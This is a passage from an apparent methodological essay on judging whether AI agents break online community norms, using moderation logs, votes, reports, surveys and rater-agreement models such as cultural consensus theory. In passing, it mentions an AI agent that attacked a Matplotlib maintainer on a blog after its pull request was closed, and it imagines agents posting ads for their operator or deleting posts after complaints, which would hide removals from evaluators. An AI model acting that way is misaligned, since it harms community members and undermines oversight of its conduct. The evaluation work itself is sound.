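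To estimate how many breaches a record misses, the evaluator has to check comments that stayed up. In this example, people might judge a random 300 of the 9,930. They would find about 14 breaches, which implies about 460 missed in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 230 to 700. Using classifiers to select likely breaches first, as Park and colleagues did, narrows the interval for the same amount of reading. The estimate still depends on the people judging the comments to recognize breaches.

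### Where the errors come from

Many breaches stay up because no moderator saw them. Moderators on large sites tend to review comments after someone reports them, so they may never see a breach that nobody reports. Park and colleagues found fewer breaches left up in subreddits with more moderators per comment. In r/AskHistorians, 0.9% of the comments left up were breaches, compared with 14.5% in r/politics. An agent's post staying up is therefore better evidence of acceptable conduct in r/AskHistorians than in r/politics.

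Moderators may also see a breach that they can't remove. In the Matplotlib case, the maintainers could close the agent's pull request, but the attack was on a blog they didn't control.

Automation often causes the opposite error, the removal of comments that broke no norm. Some subreddits let AutoModerator remove every comment that contains a listed word, while others use it only to pick out comments for a person to review. The first kind of filter would remove a comment that quoted a listed slur to complain about it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could not separate the bot's removals from those of human moderators, so some of the norms they identified may partly reflect word lists.

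Removing whole threads causes a similar problem. The researchers discarded about a million such replies, 23% of the removals they had first collected. Some of those replies were probably breaches themselves, but the removals don't show which. If an agent's reply is removed, the evaluator should check whether the comment above it was also removed.

When an author deletes a comment, the records contain no moderator's decision about it. A member may delete a comment out of shame after a rebuke, or to fix a typo. An agent that deletes a post as soon as someone complains would have no removals on its record. The evaluator needs the agent's own activity log to see what it posted, and should record the case as "unknown" until someone has looked at the exchange.

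Moderators also have their own interests. In 2016 and 2017, Reddit moderators removed 26% of the comments that abused or criticized moderators, about six times the removal rate for misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Some of those comments were pure abuse, but others were complaints about how moderators ran the subreddit, and other members may well have thought those complaints fair. Moderators can also disagree about the same comment, so a single removal may reflect one person's view.

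### Getting access to removed comments

After a moderator removed a comment, Reddit's public interface returned little more than the comment's ID, so researchers needed a copy saved before the removal. Park and colleagues had to rebuild the 2018 team's collection software and run it again to study December 2020. Spangher and colleagues identified 333,834 removals in r/WritingPrompts but recovered the original text of only 414. They have since begun saving new comments as they appear.

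Even a good copy of moderation records is incomplete. The 2018 collection contains no images or videos and often lacks the surrounding conversation. It also counts any comment that moderators removed after the first 24 hours as left up.

Ethical concerns also limit the use of these records, because people may not want researchers to preserve their removed comments. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert consulted an ethics board, avoided linking comments to their authors, and left out comments that users had deleted themselves.

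An evaluator who runs the agent has an easier task, because the agent's log already contains every post. The evaluator can check whether each post is still up after an hour, a day and a month, and save the replies each time. Willing moderators can also say whether a person or a filter removed a post, and why.

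## Do moderators agree with each other, and do members agree with them?

A removal may reflect only one moderator's view, and most members may not share it. An evaluator who uses removals as labels needs to know how often people disagree about them, because a label that depends on which moderator was online is weak evidence of a community's norms.

### What counts as a disputed case

Some subreddits publish their moderation logs by inviting an account called publicmodlogs, which reposts moderators' actions to a public feed. For *The Gray Area*, Alipour and colleagues collected five years of these logs from 24 subreddits and kept the approvals and removals, about 4.3 million actions by 783 human moderators and 67 bots on 3.7 million comments.

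All the actions on one comment make up a case, and a case is disputed if two or more moderators took opposite actions. In one example, AutoModerator removes a comment because of a word filter, a human moderator approves it, and another human removes it again. The researchers sorted cases into four groups by whether the moderators disagreed and whether any of them was a bot.

The 24 subreddits are not typical of Reddit. They chose to publish their logs, and most are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The researchers also required every subreddit to have at least 250 disputed cases with each outcome, which excludes communities whose moderators rarely overrule each other. They discarded all data from after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the data can't show whether moderators disagree more about AI agents than about people.

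### How often moderators overrule each other

*The Gray Area* reports that one in seven cases is disputed, but this seems too high. The paper bases it on the share of actions that belong to disputed cases, which is 13.54% (578,251 of 4,272,178). Each disputed case contains at least two actions, so there can be at most about 289,000 disputed cases, or about 8% (one in thirteen) of the 3.7 million comments.

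The paper's figures for humans and bots also conflict. It reports that 53.86% of disputed cases involve only human moderators, but that a bot acted first and a human last in 87% of them. Most likely, 53.86% is the share of actions in disputed cases that humans took, not a share of cases. If every disputed case had exactly two actions, that share would be about 52%, based on the figures for who acted first and last.

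On this reading, most disputes are humans correcting a filter. In 93% of the cases that went from a bot to a human, the bot removed the comment and a human then approved it. One filter for racist language caught a comment in which a European jokingly called himself a "europoor". Another, meant to block discussion of transgender topics, matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". Only 7.79% of disputed cases began and ended with a human. That is at most about 22,500 cases, or 0.6% of all comments in the logs.

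Moderators took 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments, so at least 84% of the comments received only one action. "Undisputed" therefore usually means that nobody else acted on the comment, so we can't conclude that human moderators agree 99% of the time.

Measuring agreement properly requires asking two moderators about the same comment. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) did this on a small scale. Four of the subreddit's 19 moderators judged 134 old comments, two to each comment. They disagreed with each other about 15% of the time (the paper gives both 14% and 16%) and with the original decision 26% of the time. The sample deliberately included awkward cases, such as comments that someone had reported but moderators had left up, so disagreement is probably less common for ordinary comments.

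How an evaluator asks moderators for their judgments may also affect how often they agree. Koshy and colleagues cite an older study of the technology site Slashdot, in which moderators reviewed one another's decisions and called 92% of them fair. But a moderator can think a decision is fair without being sure they would have made it. An evaluator who wants independent judgments should hide the original decision.

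### What moderators disagree about

Moderators can attach a reason to an action, but only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in *The Gray Area* had a usable one. The researchers grouped these reasons into categories based on Fiesler and colleagues' types of rules. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit enter another as a group to sway a discussion, were also more common among disputed cases. Formatting cases were mostly undisputed, since anyone can check whether a title is too long.

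Even trolling cases are mostly undisputed. If 8% of the cases with reasons are disputed, these percentages imply that about 15% of trolling cases are disputed.

Alipour and colleagues suggest that moderators dispute these kinds of conduct because judging them depends on context or the user's intent. That is plausible for trolling, since the same question can be sincere or a provocation. But most disputes start with a bot, so the categories may partly reflect which words trigger the filters. The disputes over hate speech include many like the one over the "europoor" comment, which probably no human moderator would have found difficult to judge.

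Subreddits also differ in how often moderators correct their bots' decisions. In some political subreddits, filters removed comments containing "idiot" or "insane", and moderators rarely reversed these removals. One of the removed comments was by a user who had called himself an idiot. A bot's removal that nobody reversed is therefore poor evidence that the comment broke a norm, unless a person reviewed the removal.

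### Disputed cases as a test for models

Alipour and colleagues also tried to measure how hard disputed cases are to decide. They took 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. They then calculated a quantity called pointwise V-information (PVI) for each comment:

PVI_i = log₂ p(y_i | x_i) − log₂ p̂(y_i)

Here x_i is the text of comment i and y_i is the final outcome, either "approve" or "remove". A trained model assigns that outcome the probability p(y_i | x_i) given the text, and p̂(y_i) is the outcome's frequency in the training data.

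Since half the outcomes were removals, p̂ is about 0.5. A comment scores 0.85 if the model assigns the actual outcome a probability of 90%, 0 if it assigns 50%, and −2.3 if it assigns 10%. Low scores mean the text was unhelpful or misleading. One removed comment, which described something as "a good experiment", scored −2.887, so the model had assigned removal a probability of about 7%.

Disputes between humans scored lower than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range. Disputes involving a bot scored higher, presumably because many were obvious mistakes by a filter. The researchers conclude that disputes between humans are inherently harder and that better models may not help much.

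The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. PVI measures how difficult an example is for a particular family of models (the V in the name), given the input they receive. The researchers used RoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, and showed it only the comment. A moderator could also read the thread, which may well have contained the reason for removing "a good experiment".

They also asked six larger language models to approve or remove each comment under the subreddit's rules. The table shows the results for two of the models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals.

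| Cases | Llama 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Disputed, with a bot | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Undisputed, with a bot | 0.51 | 0.39 |

A coin toss would score about 0.5. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33 on balanced cases, so GPT-5 Mini's lowest scores suggest that it strongly favored one answer. Neither model saw the surrounding conversation. Both models did only slightly better than chance even on undisputed human decisions, so disagreement between moderators can't be the only reason for their low scores.

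### Is the last action the right answer?

All these scores treat the last action on a comment as correct. When two human moderators disagreed, one approved the comment and the other removed it, so any answer a model gives matches one of them. Llama's score of 0.51 means it matched the moderator who acted last about half the time, which is a failure only if that moderator was right.

Some evidence suggests that when one moderator reverses another, the later decision is better. In 11,587 pairs of opposite actions by two human moderators, the one who reversed the decision had served 51 days longer on average (95% interval: 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But 51 days is a small difference when some moderators have served for years, and the junior moderator may still have made many of the reversals. Senior moderators may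 also win disputes because they have more authority, not because they know better what members accept.

The last action on a comment can also have little to do with the comment itself. Almost 40% of comments were in the logs because moderators had put the whole thread under review. A moderator who restores a thread approves every comment in it, including some they might have removed individually.

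An evaluator who wants to know whether a comment stayed up should use the last action as the label. One who wants to know whether moderators would remove such a comment should keep the whole sequence of actions. If a human reversed a bot, the human's decision is the better label. If two humans took opposite actions, the label should be "contested". If only a bot acted, the label should be "unknown" until a person has read the comment.

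Willing moderators can also settle contested cases together. Netsafe, an online safety organization in New Zealand, suggests that teams with mixed views agree on a threshold in advance, such as acting when two out of three moderators consider a post harmful. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that uses machine learning to help send cases to a panel of moderators. A panel's majority decision doesn't depend on which moderator acted last, though it still comes from moderators rather than members.

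### What members think of moderators' decisions

The main study by Koshy and colleagues compared moderators with members. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change it, and they award a point called a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. The researchers had approached 20 subreddits, but this was the only one that agreed to everything the study needed, including access to its private moderation data. They invited 8,376 people who had commented there to take a survey, and 798 completed it:

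1. Each person saw five comments that someone had reported, along with the post and any comment being replied to. They said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the moderators would do.
2. They tried to pick the subreddit's five rules for comments from a list that also contained five rules from other subreddits.
3. They rated their support for each real rule from 1 to 5.
4. They looked at the comments again, with the rules in front of them, and marked any rules that applied.

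Members supported the rules but often disagreed with how moderators applied them. The correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. Members' predictions of those decisions didn't match them much better than their opinions did. Members predicted removal 39% of the time for comments reported under Rule 1, which requires direct replies to challenge the original post, but moderators had removed 80% of them.

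Members' predictions about moderators closely matched the members' own opinions, with a correlation of 0.89. Members apparently assumed that moderators thought as they did. An evaluator therefore has to ask moderators directly what they would do.

Members also disagreed with each other. The last two columns of the table are calculated from counts that Koshy and colleagues published for pairs of members who judged the same comment. "Unsure" is counted as a vote against removal, as it was in their study.

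| Rule | Average support (out of 5) | Pairs that disagreed about removal | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Challenge the original post | 4.5 | 47% | 0 |
| 2. No rudeness or hostility | 4.1 | 41% | 0.16 |
| 3. No accusations of bad faith | 3.5 | 34% | 0.14 |
| 4. Award deltas properly | 4.5 | 15% | 0.27 |
| 5. Contribute something meaningful | 4.1 | 36% | 0.19 |

Members gave Rule 1 some of the strongest support, but two members judging comments under it agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Members seem not to have had a shared view of these comments, so it would be misleading to say that moderators were ignoring the community's view.

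These figures probably understate how much members agree in general. Every comment in the main sample had drawn at least one objection, so the sample left out the many comments that nobody would think of removing. The survey also asked whether comments should be removed, not whether members disapproved of them. A reply that merely agrees with the original post breaks Rule 1, but many members may find it pointless and still not want it deleted. Some respondents suggested a written warning or a lock on replies instead of removal.

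Showing members the rules brought the share of comments they judged to be violations closer to the share moderators removed. But it hardly improved the correlation between their judgments and the moderators' decisions, so the two groups were still often picking out different comments. If people disagree this much about posted rules, an evaluator shouldn't assume they will agree about how an unwritten norm applies to a borderline case.

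The survey covered one subreddit and only people who had commented there, so it missed people who only read and anyone who had left because they disliked the moderation. Respondents were also less active than the people invited, with a median of 4 comments on the subreddit in the previous month compared with 9. Adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the results.

One moderator explained that the moderators adopted Rule 3 because so many users didn't think it was rude to accuse someone of bad faith. In this case, the posted rule was a sign that members did not share the norm. A community may have less need to write down an expectation that everyone already accepts.

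### What votes can show

Members rarely take surveys, but on Reddit they often vote on comments. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, used upvotes as a sign of what communities value. They took 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. Given each comment and the one before it, GPT-4o produced up to three keywords for why people might have upvoted the comment. When two people checked a sample, 77% of the keywords fitted.

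Humor was the most widespread value. In 2016 it appeared among the top comments of all 80 subreddits, including r/science, where the moderators warned that year that they would remove jokes. Goyal and colleagues excluded removed comments, so moderators had left these comments up. An agent that joked on r/science might therefore break a posted rule, avoid removal and receive hundreds of upvotes, and the evaluator's label would depend on which of these sources they used.

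Highly upvoted comments can also be offensive. GPT-4o declined to give a reason for 135 of the 16,000, and the researchers classed 58 of its explanations as objections to offensive or derogatory language and 25 as objections to personal attacks. These communities may accept such remarks, or enough members may have enjoyed them to outvote those who didn't. The model may also have applied a stricter standard than the members did.

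Low scores are also hard to interpret. People may downvote a comment because it breaks a norm, but also because they disagree with it, think it is wrong or find it dull. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) uses comment scores to study whether political communities penalize members who also take part in r/changemyview. If low scores do reflect such penalties, they may be a reaction to a person's views or associations rather than their behavior.

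Suppose that 500 of a community's 10,000 comments break a norm and that 60% of these get a negative score. If 5% of the other comments also get a negative score because people disagree with them, then 300 breaches and 475 acceptable comments have negative scores, so fewer than four in ten of the negatively scored comments are breaches.

Reddit's displayed score can also hide disagreement. A comment starts with a score of 1, and each downvote cancels an upvote, so a comment that nobody saw has the same score as one that 40 people upvoted and 40 downvoted. An evaluator should label the second comment "contested". Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such comments.

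Being polite doesn't reliably earn upvotes either. In most of the subreddits with a statistically significant result, comments that scored higher for politeness, agreement and supportiveness were less likely to be among the most upvoted. A courteous agent may get low vote scores because its comments are bland. The evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing the agent's vote scores with those of human comments that make the same point in the same thread.

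### Reports and rebukes

A report is better evidence of a breach than a downvote because the person reporting usually has to say what is wrong. Reports on r/changemyview are anonymous, and most name one of the subreddit's rules. Some contain a reason the user wrote, and these are the most useful for finding unwritten norms, which the menu of rules doesn't list. Only moderators can see the reports, so the evaluator needs their help.

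A report is good evidence that somebody objected to a comment, but because it takes only one person to report, it is weak evidence that most members would object. In the r/changemyview survey, members usually preferred to leave reported comments up.

A public rebuke usually provides more information, because the person giving it can state the norm and others can respond. If an agent advertises its operator's product and someone replies "we don't do that here", the evaluator can check whether others support the reply, argue with it or mention earlier cases. A rebuke that several regulars endorse is fairly strong evidence that members expect each other to disapprove of the behavior, while one that they mock is evidence against the norm.

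A critical reply isn't always a rebuke; on r/changemyview, asking someone for evidence is a normal part of debate. Members can also be wrong about their community's norms, or break one themselves by correcting others too harshly. *The Gray Area* found that moderators disagreed about some comments in which users told each other to behave or calm down.

### What silence can mean

Most breaches probably draw no rebuke. Members who stay silent may not mind the post, or may not have seen it. They may also disapprove but think a reply would start an argument, or assume a moderator will deal with it.

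The problem is worse in group chats, many of which have no downvotes and no active moderator. Members who dislike a message may change the subject, reply only to other people, or complain in a separate chat that the evaluator can't see. The public record then contains nothing that looks like a sanction.

An evaluator can sometimes narrow down the explanations for silence by checking view counts or read receipts. If nobody saw the post, the silence is not evidence either way. If many people saw it, the evaluator can compare the response with what the agent normally gets. Suppose three-quarters of an agent's messages in a group chat usually get a reply, but after it posts an advertisement, none of its next five messages gets one. If each message still had the same independent chance of a reply, five silences in a row would happen about once in a thousand times.

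This would be a reason to suspect that members were shunning the agent, but not proof. If they had all gone to bed, for example, the five silences would have a single cause and the calculation would not apply. The evaluator should check whether members were still talking to one another and, if possible, ask a few of them privately what they thought of the advertisement. Without that information, the label should be "unknown".

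## Who should judge, and what should they be asked?

When a community's reactions don't settle a case, an evaluator can show people the act and ask them about it. These raters may be insiders, who belong to the community, or outsiders, such as crowd workers hired online. Insiders are harder to recruit. Fewer than one in ten people invited to the r/changemyview survey completed it. Outsiders will usually rate any act for a fee, but they may not know the norm.

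### Insiders and outsiders

The most detailed comparison of members' and non-members' judgments covers identity groups, not online communities. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) hired 828 people in the United States to rate 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. Three members of the group a post was about and three other people rated, from 1 to 5, how toxic the post would be to that group. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

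Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often overall. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. An evaluator therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by making them all more lenient.

Some of that disagreement must be due to chance. Suppose 70% of insiders and 70% of outsiders would call a certain post toxic. A majority of three raters will call it toxic about 78% of the time, so a panel of three insiders and a panel of three outsiders will disagree about 34% of the time, even though the two groups have the same views. The differences in ratings were statistically significant, so chance doesn't explain everything. To find out how much membership matters, an evaluator should also compare two separate panels of insiders. If those two panels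 disagree on 25% of posts, a 27.5% disagreement rate between insiders and outsiders is unremarkable.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared raters' judgments with a firmer standard, the emotion labels given by the people who wrote the posts. Raters from the writer's group matched those labels better than other raters did, though individual raters' scores differed only slightly between the two groups. An evaluator of norms has no equivalent check, because no single member can settle what a community expects.

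Insiders also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed, criticizes comparisons of in-group and out-group raters for treating in-group members as if they all had the same view. In an online community, a moderator, a regular of five years and someone who joined last week are all insiders. An evaluator should recruit from each of these groups and record who gave each answer. It also makes sense to leave out anyone the act was aimed at. Shambaugh knows Matplotlib's norms well, but other contributors would be better judges of an attack on him.

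Some evaluators give outsiders a description of the community. For *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models' responses fit particular communities, three hired raters chose the better of two responses, with instructions to set aside personal bias and judge solely by a written profile of the community. Labels made this way can't be better than the profile. If a profile of r/explainlikeimfive didn't mention the norm against comments that only say thanks, all three raters would probably miss it, and their agreement would make the wrong label look reliable.

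### What a rater needs to see

Raters need to see the thread because whether a message breaks a norm can depend on what came before it. In a trading group, "Sorry, it's gone" is an ordinary reply unless the seller had already accepted an offer from the person asking.

Suvarna and colleagues tested the effect of context by having GPT-4o write a comment before each post and a reply after it, in one harmful and one benign version. When the added comments changed a verdict, it tended to go from non-toxic to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to non-toxic for posts about the other groups. Context also reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, so it doesn't reliably make up for what outsiders don't know.

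These results show that context can change a verdict, but not how often it would in real threads. The reply may also have influenced the raters by showing them how someone else had reacted. An evaluator can avoid this by first showing raters the thread only up to the agent's act and asking for a verdict, then showing the replies and asking again. If the two answers differ, the evaluator should keep both, because the second may repeat a rebuke the rater has just read.

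A member's history can matter as much as the thread. Regulars may forgive a newcomer's first advertisement but not a fifth in one week, and old friends can exchange insults that would be unacceptable from a stranger. The evaluator can get an agent's history from the agent's activity log.

Precedents are earlier cases of the same conduct, with members' responses to them. They help even insiders, who may not have seen a similar case for months. But an evaluator who picks three precedents that all ended in a rebuke has largely told the raters what to answer. Choosing precedents by a fixed rule, such as the five most recent similar cases, is safer. Precedents also make it impossible to tell whether raters already knew the norm, so an evaluator who wants to test that should leave precedents out.

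### Three questions that measure different things

In the earlier forum example, 35 of 100 regulars disapprove of an agent's product link, but 80 believe that most of the others disapprove, so the verdict depends on which of these the evaluator asks about.

| Question | Likely result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do you disapprove? | 35 say yes | Members' own attitudes |
| Would most members disapprove? | 80 say yes | Members' beliefs about each other |
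| What will other raters answer, if asked whether the link is appropriate? | 80 or more expect "inappropriate" | What members think others will recognize as the norm |

Asking raters "Do you disapprove?" is the right way to measure majority disapproval, but only if the raters are a fair sample of members, because outsiders' answers show only their own views. If the question is "Would most members disapprove?", a few well-informed people may be enough, and their answers come closer to the normative expectations in Bicchieri's account. But they may assume others think as they do, as members of r/changemyview did when they predicted moderators' decisions.

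An evaluator can ask the same insiders whether they disapprove of the action and whether they think most other members do. This takes little more effort than asking one question. If 35% disapprove but 80% think most others do, the norm persists because members are mistaken about each other's views, and the evaluator needs both answers to find this out.

### Paying raters to match each other

Asking what other raters will answer has an advantage over the other two questions, because the evaluator can check the answer and pay for accuracy. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, introduced this method to study how people share money. They described one of two situations to each of 199 raters:

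- In the standard game, one person has $10 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger who has nothing.
- In the "bully" game, both people have $5, and one of them decides how much to give to the other or take from them.

In both games, the $10 can end up divided in the same eleven ways. Raters judged each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the experimenters drew one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common rating in their session. This gave raters a reason to report what they expected others to say rather than their own opinion.

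The table shows the commonest ratings for three of the divisions, with the share of raters who gave them.

| Decider's and other person's money | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $8 and $2 | Give $2: somewhat inappropriate (51%) | Take $3: very inappropriate (55%) |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4: somewhat appropriate (61%) | Take $1: somewhat inappropriate (46%) |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5: very appropriate (83%) | Give or take nothing: very appropriate (89%) |

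Raters judged taking more harshly than giving, even when the final amounts were the same. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more people would split the money equally in the bully game than in the standard game, and that those who didn't would more often take everything. They then had 106 other people play the games for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 37% chose the equal split in the bully game and 17% in the standard game. Among those who left the other person less than $5, 52% left nothing in the bully game and 40% in the standard game.

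Both predictions were correct, which is good evidence that the ratings measured something that guides behavior. Krupka and Weber also estimated how people trade money against norms, using the formula

u(a) = β × π(a) + γ × N(a)

Here u(a) is how attractive action a is, π(a) is the money it brings, and N(a) is its average rating, from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. The weights on money (β) and rating (γ) were estimated at 0.656 and 1.858. Moving from the worst rating to the best raises N by 2, so that change was worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or about $5.66.

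An evaluator of agents could show members an act and its thread, ask them to rate the act on the same scale, and pay those who match the most common answer. As a check like Krupka and Weber's second experiment, the evaluator could then compare the ratings with what members avoid doing or rebuke others for doing.

One objection to paying raters for matching answers is that they may match by relying on a stereotype. On a gaming server whose regulars insist on courtesy, for example, outsiders rating an insult may all assume that gamers don't mind insults, so they answer "appropriate" and collect the payment. The evaluator sees strong agreement on a wrong answer. Insiders can make a similar mistake by basing their answers on a posted rule, such as a ban on downvoting, because everybody knows the rule even if nobody cares about it.

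Krupka and Weber claim only that the method reveals a norm if people broadly agree on one and use that agreement to match each other. They left out a neutral rating because raters could have settled on it regardless of what they thought of the act. They also worried that a scale with too many points would lead raters to look for other ways to match. But changing the scale won't stop outsiders from sharing a stereotype. A better precaution is to pay outsiders for matching the most common answer among insiders, and to check that answer against the views insiders give in private.

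Outsiders can judge a norm well when it is familiar to everyone. *Identifying social norms using coordination games: spectators vs. stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) used the same method to ask about giving money in the dictator game. The norms it identified hardly depended on whether the raters were deciders, recipients or uninvolved third parties. But those third parties had presumably shared things before, whereas someone who has never visited r/askscience has no such experience of its norms.

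Paying raters to match each other's answers also hides how divided the members are. A rater who knows that 70% of members accept an act should answer "appropriate" even if they hate it.

### When most raters don't know the norm

Majority votes fail when only a minority of raters know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The evaluator then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people gave than the group predicted.

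Suppose an evaluator asks 100 users of r/explainlikeimfive whether regulars there object to comments that only say thanks. Sixty say no, and on average they predict that 90% of people will say no. The other forty say yes because they have seen moderators remove such comments. They know many people are unaware of the norm, so they predict that 70% will say no.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share |
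|---|---|---|
| No, they don't object | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% | 60% |
| Yes, they object | 18% | 40% |

"Yes" loses the vote but is the surprisingly popular answer. To see why it might be right, suppose 60% of people would say no if the norm existed and 90% would if it didn't. The majority says no either way, so the majority verdict doesn't show whether the norm exists. If people know roughly how the vote would go in each case, but not which case is real, they will predict that between 60% and 90% will say no. If 60% actually do, that is lower than predicted, which suggests that the norm exists.

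In Prelec and colleagues' example, most people wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know it's Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a nearly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

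All those questions had answers that didn't depend on the respondents' opinions, but a norm depends on what members think, so the wording of the question matters. Suppose the evaluator asks a representative sample of members "Do you disapprove?", and 40% say yes when the average prediction was that 20% would. The rule would select "yes", although most members said they don't disapprove. The rule makes sense only for questions about what the community expects, where some raters can know more than others.

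The rule also needs at least some raters who know the norm, and raters can manipulate its result. A rater who wants the verdict "breach" can predict that hardly anyone will choose it, which makes that answer look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring method that rewards accurate predictions as well as surprisingly common answers.

### Estimating how much each rater knows

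If an evaluator has many acts to label, the pattern of agreement between raters can show who knows the norms best. In 1986 anthropologists faced much the same problem when they interviewed people about an unfamiliar culture, because they knew neither the right answers nor which informants to trust. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both. Their method, cultural consensus theory, rests on three assumptions:

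- Every question has one correct answer, and it is the same for all the raters.
- Raters answer independently, so they agree only because each of them knows something about the correct answers.
- Each rater is equally likely to know the answer to any of the questions.

A rater's competence, d, is the probability that they know the answer. If they don't know it, they guess, and on a yes/no question half of their guesses will be right. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

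d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

Two raters agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their competences are d₁ and d₂, the probability of agreement is

(1 + d₁)/2 × (1 + d₂)/2 + (1 − d₁)/2 × (1 − d₂)/2 = (1 + d₁d₂)/2

Therefore, 2 × agreement − 1 = d₁d₂. The evaluator can observe how often two raters agree without knowing any correct answers. Each pair of raters gives one equation, so three raters give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label the same set of acts.

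| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the figures for Ana's two pairs and dividing by the figure for the third pair gives the square of her competence, 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben's is then 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, and Chloe's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. With more than three raters, the equations won't all hold exactly, so the evaluator looks for the competences that fit them best.

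Each judge's competence then determines how much their vote counts. Ana and Ben are right 90% of the time and Chloe 80%. Suppose Ana votes "breach" and Ben and Chloe vote "no breach".

- If the act was a breach, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018.
- If it wasn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072.

If a breach and no breach were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a breach is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.072), or 20%. Ana's and Ben's answers cancel out because the two are equally reliable, so only Chloe's answer changes the odds. But breaches are usually rare. If 5% of acts are breaches, the same three answers put the chance at about 1.3%.

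Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions about general knowledge. The competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores. The method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers, missing one on a question that most students got wrong. Four of the students, two of them weak, were enough to recover 37. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine raters with an average competence of 0.7 would be enough to classify 95% of such questions at a confidence level of 99%.

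Small panels must still judge many acts. If Ana and Ben agree on 41 of 50 acts, the 95% interval for their true rate of agreement is roughly 0.71 to 0.93, so the product of their competences could be from about 0.43 to 0.85.

The assumption that people guess evenly when they don't know the answer is a more serious problem for norms. Someone who knows nothing about a community will probably say "no breach" by default. Three such people would agree on every act, so the equations would give each of them a competence of 1. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that counting matches is sensitive to this kind of bias, and suggest comparing the results with a version that uses covariance. Covariance measures whether two raters' answers vary together, so a rater who always gives the same answer gets no credit. Including many likely breaches among the acts also makes such raters easier to spot.

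The method also requires a question about shared knowledge. Romney and colleagues warn that it doesn't apply to personal preferences, so raters should answer "Would most members disapprove?" rather than "Do you disapprove?"

### Testing for a single shared culture

These calculations mean little unless the raters share a set of norms, which cultural consensus theory provides a way to test. If there is only one set of correct answers, a single competence score for each rater should explain how much each pair of raters agrees, apart from chance variation. To check this, the evaluator uses factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that explain a table of correlations or agreements. The raters pass if they all have positive scores on the first factor, that factor is several times as large as the second, and the remaining factors are all small.

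Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 informants said whether each disease was contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%. The informants' average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. But when 23 informants said whether each disease needed a hot or cold remedy, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 informants had negative values on the first. The same people can therefore share one set of beliefs and not another, so an evaluator should run the test separately for each type of conduct, such as advertising or personal criticism.

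Suppose half of a software project's contributors think AI agents may take beginners' tasks and half think they mustn't. When judging such acts, two contributors from opposite camps might agree only 30% of the time. That gives 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, which can't be the product of two competences between 0 and 1, so the model can't represent people who confidently hold opposite views.

When the test fails, the evaluator shouldn't use the model's answers as labels, even if they look confident. The evaluator should first check for a simple cause, such as a confusing question or a mixture of unrelated acts. If the test still fails, there may be several groups with their own norms. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes how this can produce more than one "ground truth", and evaluators can use extensions of the theory to look for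 such groups. If each group passes the test separately, the evaluator can label an act once for each group and say whose norm it broke.

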